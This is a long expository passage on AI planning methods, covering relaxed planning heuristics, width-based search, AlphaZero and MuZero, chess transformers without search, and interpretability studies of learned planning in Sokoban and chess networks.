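In the three-block problem, where C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C, a relaxed plan goes as follows:

1. Unstack C from A. Now A is clear, and the hand holds C. But the hand still counts as empty, and C still counts as clear.
2. Pick up A.
3. Stack A on B. B still counts as clear.
4. Pick up B, although A is on top of it.
5. Stack B on C, although the hand never put C down.

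This plan has five actions, and the real one has six, the extra action being to put C down. The estimate is close, and the planner got it without knowing anything about blocks except the rules. But it does less well in the states that come next:

| State | Actions in the relaxed plan | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 6 |
| After unstacking C from A | 5 | 5 |
| After picking up B | 4 | 7 |
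| After stacking B on C, with C still on A | 4 | 8 |
| After unstacking C and putting it on the table | 4 | 4 |

The first action can be either unstacking C or picking up B. The relaxed estimate wrongly favours picking up B, because in a world without deletions B can go on top of C and C can still come off A. This is the same mistake the short-sighted planner made in the first section.

Real planners get out of the trap because they keep a list of the states they haven't explored yet. After exploring the two states in the trap and finding nothing new, the planner goes back to the state with C in the hand and reaches the goal from there. With favourable tie-breaking, it explores eight of the 22 possible states. So the estimate can be wrong in places, as long as the detours it causes are short.

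The relaxed estimate is least useful when deletions make a problem difficult. A delivery truck in a relaxed world never runs out of fuel, so a plan that strands the real truck can look as good as one that fills the tank. The hash lock is an extreme case. The planner would need one fact for "this bit is 0" and another for "this bit is 1", and without deletions both can be true at once. Soon every bit in the calculation has both values, the relaxed lock opens, and the estimate doesn't help in choosing digits. For the pin lock, by contrast, the relaxed plan is the combination, since only the right digit raises each pin.

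### Landmarks

A *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. In the three-block problem, the hand must hold A at some point, because that is the only way to get A onto B. Before that, A must be clear, and before that, the hand must hold C. The hand must also hold B at some point. These four facts and the two goal conditions make six landmarks that aren't true at the start.

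Planners can use the relaxed rules to find landmarks. To test a fact, the planner removes every action that would add it and checks whether the goal is still reachable under the relaxed rules. If it isn't, it isn't reachable under the real rules either, so the fact is a landmark. The test misses some landmarks, but every fact it identifies is a landmark.

Another estimate counts the landmarks still to be reached, and it favors the correct first move. Unstacking C leaves four landmarks, because it reaches two at once (the hand holds C, and A is clear), while picking up B leaves five. Some planners combine the two estimates, including LAMA, which researchers often use as a baseline.

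### Searching for novelty

Width-based search needs no estimate of the distance to the goal. The simplest form, IW(1), explores outward from the start and keeps a new state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. IW(2) keeps a state if it contains a new pair of facts, and so on for larger numbers. With ten blocks there are 121 possible facts ("D is on F", "G is clear") and 7,260 pairs of them, so IW(2) keeps at most 7,260 of the tens of millions of possible states.

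The method works well if the goal is a single fact. Researchers found that small widths are enough to reach such goals in many standard planning domains, however many objects there are. If the goal has several conditions, the planner can pursue them one at a time, but in the three-block problem it fails if it puts B on C first and never undoes that.

Width-based search also works with a black-box simulator, as long as the states are readable. It uses only the facts that are true in the states the simulator returns, not the rules that produce them. Researchers have used it on Atari games. The console has 128 bytes of memory, and a fact can be "byte 17 holds the value 203". Each byte has 256 possible values, which makes 32,768 facts, so IW(1) keeps at most that many states, even though the planner has no description of what the bytes mean.

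Whether IW(1) can open the combination lock depends on what the states contain. If the simulator returns the position of the pins, each correct digit creates a new fact and IW(1) opens the lock in at most 200 tries. If the state contains only the digits entered so far, IW(1) soon encounters every digit in every position, prunes nearly all the remaining states, and stops without finding the combination. Only a width of 20 guarantees finding it, and at that width the method is exhaustive search. Width-based search is therefore consistent with the exponential bounds, because it gives up the guarantee of solving every problem to be fast on the ones where progress is visible.

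### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks relaxation works far beyond formal planning problems. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), he objected to the common picture of search as proposing many complete plans and discarding the bad ones. He calls this "babble and prune" and doesn't think people plan that way. Someone with a full diary who is planning a trip to the shops first looks for a free hour, because time is the tight constraint. They can choose the shop later, because there are plenty. Choosing the hour rules out most possible plans before they have considered any in detail.

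On his account, a general-purpose planner generates its own heuristics. It ignores most of the constraints, solves what is left, uses that solution to narrow the search, and then puts the other constraints back. The straight-line distance that guides route planners is one such heuristic, because it is the length of the shortest route when every obstacle is ignored. The delete relaxation automates the same idea, with a fixed choice of what to ignore.

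Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time should look for a free hour first, whether they are planning a holiday or a meeting. He gives two reasons. First, an environment has stable constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and limited money, which apply to every goal in it. Second, distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary quantities, so a planner can ignore most of the detail. If he is right, the builder of a planner has to find good heuristics only once per environment, and each further goal takes little extra work.

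The hash lock is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim. Entering eighty sevens is trivial in the same environment where opening the lock is infeasible, and no heuristic learned on the first goal helps with the second. Wentworth expects general-purpose search to handle a broad range of realistic problems, but not every problem, and he acknowledges that solving every problem with a short description would be NP-hard.

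Realistic problems, unlike the lock, usually offer other ways to reach the goal. A thief who can't work out the combination can use a drill or bribe the owner. The exponential bounds hold for a fixed set of actions, and adding actions can make a problem easier or harder. That favours Wentworth's side because it gives a reason to expect many easy routes in the world, but it doesn't show how many there are. The success of classical planners doesn't show this either, because the standard benchmarks describe tidy worlds and get harder mainly by adding more of the same objects, while a real task comes with many irrelevant objects.

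In the comments on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because a planner can only drop a constraint if it has already divided the problem into constraints. He also thought that each step must still involve proposing and discarding options, even if it's only a computer going through a list of shops. Wentworth replied that trying options is fine once the subproblem is small, but that it scales terribly with the number of things to decide, and that most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones.

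### Relaxing a neural predictor

Lang's objection matters most for learned world models. In PDDL each constraint is a separate piece of text that a program can delete. A neural network that predicts video may have learned just as reliably that a hand can't lift a block from under another, but that knowledge is spread over millions of weights along with everything else, so no one can remove it by deleting a line. For planning, then, even the complete network may be little more than a black-box simulator.

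Width-based search doesn't need the rules, but it needs states made of meaningful facts. A video frame of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about a million possible facts of the form "this pixel has this shade". A flicker of light makes some of them true for the first time, so the search keeps almost every state. The method needs a description in terms of objects and positions, which a predictor may not contain in a form that anyone can read out.

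One way round this is to learn readable rules. Several research groups have trained systems that produce PDDL-style descriptions directly from data, and others ask language models to write the PDDL. A classical planner can then apply relaxation and landmarks to these descriptions. But the written rules may leave out things that the network predicts correctly, so the planner can no longer rely on having a perfect model.

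The network itself might also do some of the search. Wentworth expects training to produce general-purpose search inside networks, because one compact method that serves many goals takes fewer parameters than many specialised ones. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued the opposite, wrote in the comments that the existence of general heuristic generators had moved him a long way towards this view, but he rejected the argument from compactness. He argued that if training favoured compact solutions, people should be able to shrink a large language model ten- or a hundredfold, but in practice performance falls sharply after about a factor of two. *Searching for Search* is more doubtful still, and says that we have very little idea which algorithms neural networks learn, or even what should count as search.

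A language model, unlike a video predictor, can answer questions about which constraints are tight. People write about constraints such as full diaries and melting ice cream, so a model trained on their text can list similar ones for a new task. If the lists are good, they would answer part of Lang's objection.

Even with a readable state, each step of the search takes much longer with a large neural predictor than with written rules. In ten-block Blocksworld, at most ten actions are possible at any point, so IW(2) makes at most about 73,000 predictions. A program that uses the written rules and makes a million predictions a second finishes in under a tenth of a second. If a neural predictor takes a second per prediction, the same search takes up to about twenty hours, unless the user can run many copies at once.

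## Game-playing systems that search with a given or learned model

In board games, the world model takes very little computation because the rules are short, exact and quick to run. Almost all the computation behind a strong program therefore goes to planning. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built three programs whose published figures allow a rough estimate of that amount. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were given the rules, while MuZero had to learn a model. All three plan by Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network.

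### Monte Carlo tree search

Exhaustive search spends as much on a hopeless move as on a promising one. Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort unevenly. It grows a tree of positions by running many *simulations*, each of which adds one position in four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree, taking the move with the highest score each time, until it comes to a move it hasn't tried.
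2. **Expansion.** It uses the world model to find the position this move leads to, and adds that position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who is winning there. Older programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game. DeepMind's three programs ask a neural network, which returns a value for the position and a probability for each possible next move (the *prior*).
4. **Backup.** It adds the new value to the running average of every move on the path back to the start.

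The score used in selection is

$$Q(a)+1.25\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$ (zero if the program hasn't tried it), $P(a)$ is its prior, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and $N$ is the total for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits.

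Suppose White can play L or R, and the network gives them priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Values are White's chance of winning, and when it is Black's turn the program scores moves by Black's chance instead. Five simulations might go like this:

| Simulation | Score of L | Score of R | New position | Its value | Average for L | Average for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | After L | 0.5 | 0.50 | – |
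| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | After L and Black's likeliest reply | 0.1 | 0.30 | – |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | After R | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | After R and Black's likeliest reply | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | After R, that reply and White's answer | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

L and R tie at the first simulation, so the program tries L, which has the higher prior. The second simulation shows that Black has a strong reply to L. This lowers L's average, so the other three simulations go to R. The program then plays R because it has more visits, but without the search it would have played L.

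Averaging over many positions also limits the damage from a bad evaluation. Conventional chess engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will play its best move, so one badly misjudged position can determine the result of the whole search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that errors tend to cancel in an average, and that this may be why a neural network, which makes occasional large mistakes, works better in a search that averages than earlier networks did with alpha-beta.

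### Training a network to copy the search

In the example, the network's policy was 60/40 in favour of L, and the search divided its visits 40/60 in favour of R. The visits are the better guide, so they can serve as a training target. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself, searching before every move, and then adjusts the network to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

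Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the value the network predicted, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of search visits each move received, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's move probabilities. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better training target. The process starts from random play and uses no human games.

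AlphaGo Zero, the first of the three programs, used this method for Go. According to lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2024), it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, running 1,600 simulations before each move. DeepMind (2017) reported that it then won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

DeepMind also trained a version for 40 days. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives its rating as 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. AlphaGo Lee, the version that won in 2016, was rated 3,739. With search switched off, the 40-day network simply played its most probable move and was rated 3,055. It was still much weaker without search, even after 40 days of training to copy it. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the full system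 would win about 200,000 games for each one it lost to its own network.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to three games, with a separate network for each. These are the figures Silver and colleagues give:

| | Chess | Shogi (Japanese chess) | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games against itself | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time per 800-simulation search | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
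| Opponent in the test match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were the leading conventional programs. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's network made up for searching nearly 900 times fewer positions. Stockfish had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move in that match, which may have held it back. DeepMind later played a longer match on more generous terms, giving Stockfish 32 gigabytes and three hours per game, plus extra time for each move, according to the chess news site ChessBase. DeepMind (2018) reported that Stockfish still searched about a thousand times faster than AlphaZero.

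AlphaZero could search less during play because it had already searched a great deal in training. If a chess game lasts about 90 moves, counting both sides, its 44 million training games took around four billion searches and three trillion simulations. The hardware figures support this estimate. AlphaZero played the games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), which can run about four billion searches in nine hours at 40 milliseconds a search. According to ChessBase, one of these chips is comparable to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time, for running a trained network.

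### MuZero

MuZero does without the rules during search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a network in three parts:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,\,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad \mathbf{p}^k,\,v^k=f(s^k)$$

The *representation function* $h$ turns recent observations into a block of numbers called the hidden state. For Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. For Atari games, they are the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* $f$ returns a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

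The search is the one described above, with $g$ in place of the rules. MuZero runs $h$ once per move, and each simulation calls $g$ and $f$ at most once. In the scoring formula, it replaces the constant 1.25 with

$$1.25+\log\left(\frac{N+19{,}653}{19{,}652}\right)$$

which is still only 1.29 after 800 visits, so untried moves get slightly more weight in very long searches. Atari scores have no fixed maximum, so MuZero also rescales the average values to lie between the lowest and highest in the current tree.

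To train the network, MuZero takes a position from a past game and the five actions that followed it. It applies $h$ to the observations up to that point and then applies $g$ five times, feeding in the actions that it really took. At each step it compares three predictions with what it now knows:

$$l=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[l^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k},\mathbf{p}^k)\right]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

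The predicted reward $r^k$ should match the reward $u$ that MuZero received. The value $v^k$ should match $z$, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari, the next ten rewards plus an estimate of the rewards after them. The policy $\mathbf{p}^k$ should match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that each action received in the search at that point. Board games have no rewards before the end, so training on them leaves out the reward term. Training propagates the errors in all three predictions back through the five steps and adjusts $g$ and $h$ as well as $f$.

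This formula doesn't compare the hidden state with the real board or screen, so the position five moves ahead can't necessarily be reconstructed from it. The search doesn't need that position, because it uses only rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the hidden states can represent the situation in whatever way helps to predict these quantities. Earlier systems that predicted every pixel used much of their capacity on details that didn't affect the score, such as the colour of a wall. If the predicted rewards add up to the same total as the real ones, planning in the model is as good as planning in the real game, even if the two barely resemble each other.

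MuZero's model is narrower than an ordinary world model because it was trained throughout to serve one planner with one goal, so it may lack the information needed for other purposes. MuZero therefore provides little evidence about how hard it is to add a planner to a predictor that someone else has already trained. It also relied partly on the real rules of the game, which supplied the final result and the legal moves in the current position, but not the legal moves in the positions it simulated.

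### MuZero's results and longer searches

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and did slightly better in Go with a somewhat smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari games, scoring each game so that random play counts as 0 per cent and a human tester as 100 per cent. MuZero's median score was 2,041 per cent, against 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier system, which learned without a world model. MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reran the search on positions from old games, using its latest network, to get fresh training targets. It reached a median of 731 per cent with a hundredth of the usual experience.

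However, MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753, and did almost as badly in *Pitfall* and *Venture*. Like the combination lock, *Montezuma's Revenge* gives no points until the player has got through a long series of ladders, ropes and jumps. Until MuZero happens to reach a reward, it has nothing from which to learn a value function that could guide its search.

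Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied the search length in fully trained systems. In Go, MuZero and AlphaZero had both trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, and both kept getting stronger with searches of up to ten seconds. MuZero matched AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero searched with the true rules. In Atari, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off. Even a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy's first choice, did well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model, and that the policy had already learned most of the benefit of search.

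The policy had learned from the search during training, though. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a network of the same size trained without search learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. It used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action directly from experience. Training with search worked even at six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

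### Comparing the hardware

AlphaZero didn't have to learn the rules and MuZero did, so the difference between their training bills might show what a model costs:

| | AlphaZero | MuZero (board games) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules during search | Given | Learned |
| Chips playing games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 1,000 third-generation TPUs |
| Chips training the network | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 third-generation TPUs |
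| Training steps | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Positions per step | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Layers in the main network (residual blocks) | 20 | 16 |

MuZero used a fifth as many chips, though it had more to learn. But its third-generation chips are faster, and Schrittwieser and colleagues don't say how many hours the board games took, so we can't tell from the table which system used more computation in total. The chip counts therefore don't establish that learning the model added almost no computation and that nearly all of it went into learning to choose well.

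AlphaZero may also have used more computation than it needed. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) measured how playing strength grows with computation in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, and extrapolated to DeepMind's systems. The extrapolation suggests that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have played better with the same training time if their networks had been up to a hundred times larger, and that they kept training long after their progress had slowed. This is a long extrapolation from small games and a simpler type of network, and larger networks take longer to choose a move. But if it is even partly right, the computation used to train AlphaZero is an overestimate of what learning to play well requires.

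The division of chips within MuZero gives a cleaner comparison of search and training. In board games, about 98 per cent of the chips ran searches to play games, and the other 2 per cent trained the whole network, including the policy and value as well as the model. This still doesn't separate planning from model learning exactly, because the games also supplied the model's training data. But somebody who only wanted to predict legal play in Go could collect data from fast games without search. MuZero ran 800 simulations before every move because its training required good moves. In Atari, where it ran only 50, a fifth of the chips trained the network.

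AlphaZero is the best evidence that planning took most of the computation in these game-playing systems. It had a perfect model from the start of training and still used about 45,000 chip-hours of self-play to become good at chess. This holds for board games, where the rules are short and good moves are hard to find. For a household robot, the share of computation used for planning could easily be different.

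### Where search helps MuZero

MuZero searches for three purposes: to produce training targets, to choose its moves during training (which determines what experience it gets), and to choose its moves once training is over. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the three. They used eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a nine-by-nine board, and three simulated bodies that have to swing, run or stand. They gave an untrained policy a score of 0 and the full system a score of 100, and took the median over all tasks:

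| Full tree search used for | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one-step look-ahead for training targets only) | 46.7 |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Both | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing moves after training | 100 |

Search during training accounts for most of the improvement. Switching the search off after training lowered the score on the median task by about a tenth. The score fell much more on Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that must swing itself upright) and Go.

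The search during training didn't have to be deep, either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two moves ahead, performance dropped little on most tasks and stayed reasonable even on Sokoban and Go. They also tried a simpler planner that compares only the immediate actions and samples later ones from the policy, and it did as well as the full tree search on everything but Go. More simulations generally helped up to a point, but too many hurt performance on many tasks.

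They then replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which directly tests how much a perfect world model helps a trained planner. With 25 to 625 simulations per move, the median gain was about two percentage points. The score on *Ms. Pac-Man* more than doubled, but the simulator for that game included hidden information, such as when the ghosts stop being edible.

Breadth-first search did far worse with the same perfect simulator. It tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the result with the highest value. This played much worse than the policy did without any search. The value function had learned from positions that the policy tends to reach, and it was unreliable elsewhere. Breadth-first search also visits those other positions and picks whichever has the most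 inflated value. Monte Carlo tree search mostly avoids this problem because its prior keeps it close to positions that the policy tends to reach.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested a common argument for having a world model, that search helps in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the small Pac-Man game and then moved them to new mazes. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which scores dropped sharply as errors in the model built up. With the real simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

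In that last test, the agents had an exact world model, a good search algorithm and a generous amount of computation for each move, but they did not play well because they lacked a policy and a value function suited to the new mazes. This is evidence against the idea that a planner is a trivial addition to a good model. Hamrick and colleagues add that if the policy and value function do work in new situations, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model there at all. They caution that they studied single tasks, mostly without hidden information or chance.

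### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from three by three to nine by nine, and tested them with search trees of between one and 512 positions.

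On the largest board, ten times as much training cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position. The result surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to take much less compute than training, because search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise.

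Whether longer training or more search uses less computation overall depends on how many decisions the system will make. If training took as much computation as ten million moves of play, training ten times as long would add the equivalent of 90 million moves. If it then cut the computation per move by fourteen-fifteenths, it would save computation overall after about 96 million moves. A company with many users would train for longer. Someone with a stolen network who wants only a few good decisions would do better to search more, and wouldn't need the company's training budget, but the network they start from would already contain a policy and a value function.

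Jones also measured how the computation needed for planning grows when the world model hardly changes. The rules of Hex are the same on every board except for the width, yet the computation needed to learn perfect play rose about sevenfold with each increase in width, or nearly 120,000-fold from the smallest board to the largest. The total was still modest, since a player could learn perfect play on the nine-by-nine board in under three hours on a single graphics card. A player with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the same win rate would result if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of computation and the highest number won.

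*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises results from Connect Four and Pentago in which playing strength also rose predictably with training computation and network size. A developer can therefore use smaller experiments on the same game to estimate how much computation a planner will need.

### Chess without search

DeepMind later tried to move all of the search into training. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human chess games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these evaluations. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and picks the one with the highest value. It does not search future positions,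 so it needs no world model beyond a list of the legal moves.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memory can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also made several programs play each other, with these ratings:

| | Without search | With search |
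|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (policy), 1,992 (value) | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 (policy), 2,418 (value) | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | 2,711 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. In the right-hand column, both programs ran 400 simulations per move. The "value" figures come from looking one move ahead and choosing the position with the best value. These ratings are on a different scale from the rating against humans, and the programs differ in what they see and how they trained, so only the large gaps are informative. Search added between 440 and 700 rating points to the two self-taught programs. The transformer finished about 400 rating points below the engine it had learned from, which means the engine would take about 91 per cent of the points in a match between them.

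Making the network larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling from there added 40. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that scale alone may not close the gap to Stockfish. Part of the gap exists because the transformer's input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

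Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on a single processor to produce the 15.3 billion evaluations in the training data. Stockfish relies on a small network trained on the evaluations of an earlier version, which used rules of thumb that people had worked out over decades of chess programming. The transformer plays without searching because Stockfish had already searched from each of 530 million positions and people had spent years improving the engine.

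A network can also learn some of this skill without an engine's help. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model from 2023 that learned chess as a by-product of predicting text. It reached a rating of 1,755 against other programs on Lichess, compared with 2,299 for the largest transformer, and solved two-thirds of a set of chess puzzles, compared with the transformer's 95 per cent. Its training text includes records of games by people who were planning their moves, so its skill also depends on planning done by others.

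Each of these networks learned a single goal. AlphaZero's value function estimates the chance of winning, so it would be a poor guide for a player who wanted to move the king to the far side of the board, even though the rules of chess would be the same. A new goal would need new self-play or new evaluations from an engine built for it. DeepMind's experiments don't test Wentworth's claim that good heuristics carry over from one goal to the next, because they test each system only on the goal it was trained for.

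## Planning found inside networks that have no search routine

A network that plays chess at grandmaster level without a search routine might recognise good moves from patterns alone, or it might do some look-ahead internally. If training can produce look-ahead inside a network, someone who obtains that network may need to add little to make it plan. It would also be harder to build a powerful predictor that contains no planner.

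### Whether prediction needs planning

Some people who work on AI risk doubt that anyone will be able to separate a capable world model from an agent, partly because of what it takes to predict skilled people. A chess master's next move often depends on a position she foresees several moves later, so a program that predicts her moves in unfamiliar positions has to work out much of what she foresaw. People also write proofs, software and legal arguments with a goal in mind, so a model that predicts such text well has to find steps that serve the goal.

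The argument also applies to reasoning. An engineer checking whether a bridge will hold has to decide which loads to calculate first, which to ignore and when to stop, and she chooses according to what will help her find the answer. A system that answers hard questions about the world has to choose its intermediate steps in a similar way. On this view, it is already planning, with a correct answer as its goal.

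The argument has gaps. A predictor needs only the result of someone's planning, and may be able to reach it by a shortcut. For example, if a Blocksworld operator always takes the towers apart and rebuilds them, a model could predict the moves without looking ahead. A model that predicts only how blocks fall has no planner to imitate. The argument is strongest for models that predict human behaviour on problems too varied for shortcuts.

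The usual reply is that predicting a plan is different from pursuing one. A commentator can foresee that White will sacrifice a knight without wanting White to win, and training rewards a predictor for being right about White's move, whoever wins. This answers the worry that the predictor has aims of its own well, but, as with Scientist AI, a user who wants to win can still ask for the predicted move and play it.

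If developers could remove the agent from a capable system and keep the rest, they could use what remained to monitor the original system.

### Reading a plan out of a network

To find out whether a network plans, researchers often train a *probe*, a very simple classifier that tries to predict something about the future, such as a later move, from the network's internal activations. A probe's success doesn't prove that the network plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. The stronger test is to alter the activations that seem to hold the plan and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

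The most detailed work of this kind is on Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning it learned from rewards alone, with no separate world model and no search routine. Its internal memory is a grid that matches the board, and it runs its three layers three times before every move. Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when it processed the first position several times before moving, which they took as a sign of planning.

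In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plan using probes. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The predicted directions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. When the agent was made to wait five steps before acting, the predictions became steadily more accurate during the wait.

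They then built levels with a short route and a long one. A probe has a vector $w$ for each of its possible answers, and adding the vector to the activations $g$ at a square,

$$g' = g + w,$$

pushes the network towards that answer. Bush and colleagues added "never" along the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route. In the last layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

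Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead the network plans. On hard levels, their probe could predict more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. The median solution to an ordinary level is 30 steps long, so the network often holds something close to a complete solution. When they altered the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the change about half the time, and it followed at least one of the three possible changes 82.5 per cent of the time. It tended not to follow changes that would obviously jam a box. The network usually formed a better plan once they stopped interfering with a bad one.

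At the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. The decoded plan improved about 60 per cent faster per step during these circles than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps first removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Training had apparently taught the agent to give up some reward for extra computation.

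### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store parts of paths. A high number in one channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The plan forms roughly as follows:

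1. The network marks a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target.
2. Small grids of weights extend each marked path by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other weights let a path turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for a different route.
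4. Where two paths conflict, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers survives.

The weights that extend a path to the right also encode the game's rule that pushing a box right moves it one square right. These weights are part of both a world model and a planner, so nobody could delete the planner and keep the model. This is the clearest evidence for the view that the two are inseparable, although the network has only 1.29 million parameters and plays one puzzle.

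It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best, because they didn't find a value attached to each plan. The later work found competing paths and a mechanism for choosing between them, which comes closer to search. But the network doesn't store the length of a path. It usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one joins up first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one.

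Nobody designed this planner, but training it took a lot of experience. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million moves, which would take a person about eight years at one move per second. Extending the planner afterwards took much less. The network normally plays on 10-by-10 boards, and the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, which they could do only because they already knew which weights to change.

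### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual tree search, so it picked each move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because these were most likely to need look-ahead. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

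The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of the position so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for one square at one layer into a run on the original. If this makes the correct move much less likely, the activations that were replaced must have held information used to choose it. In the example, the relevant square is h4, which is not involved until White's second turn.

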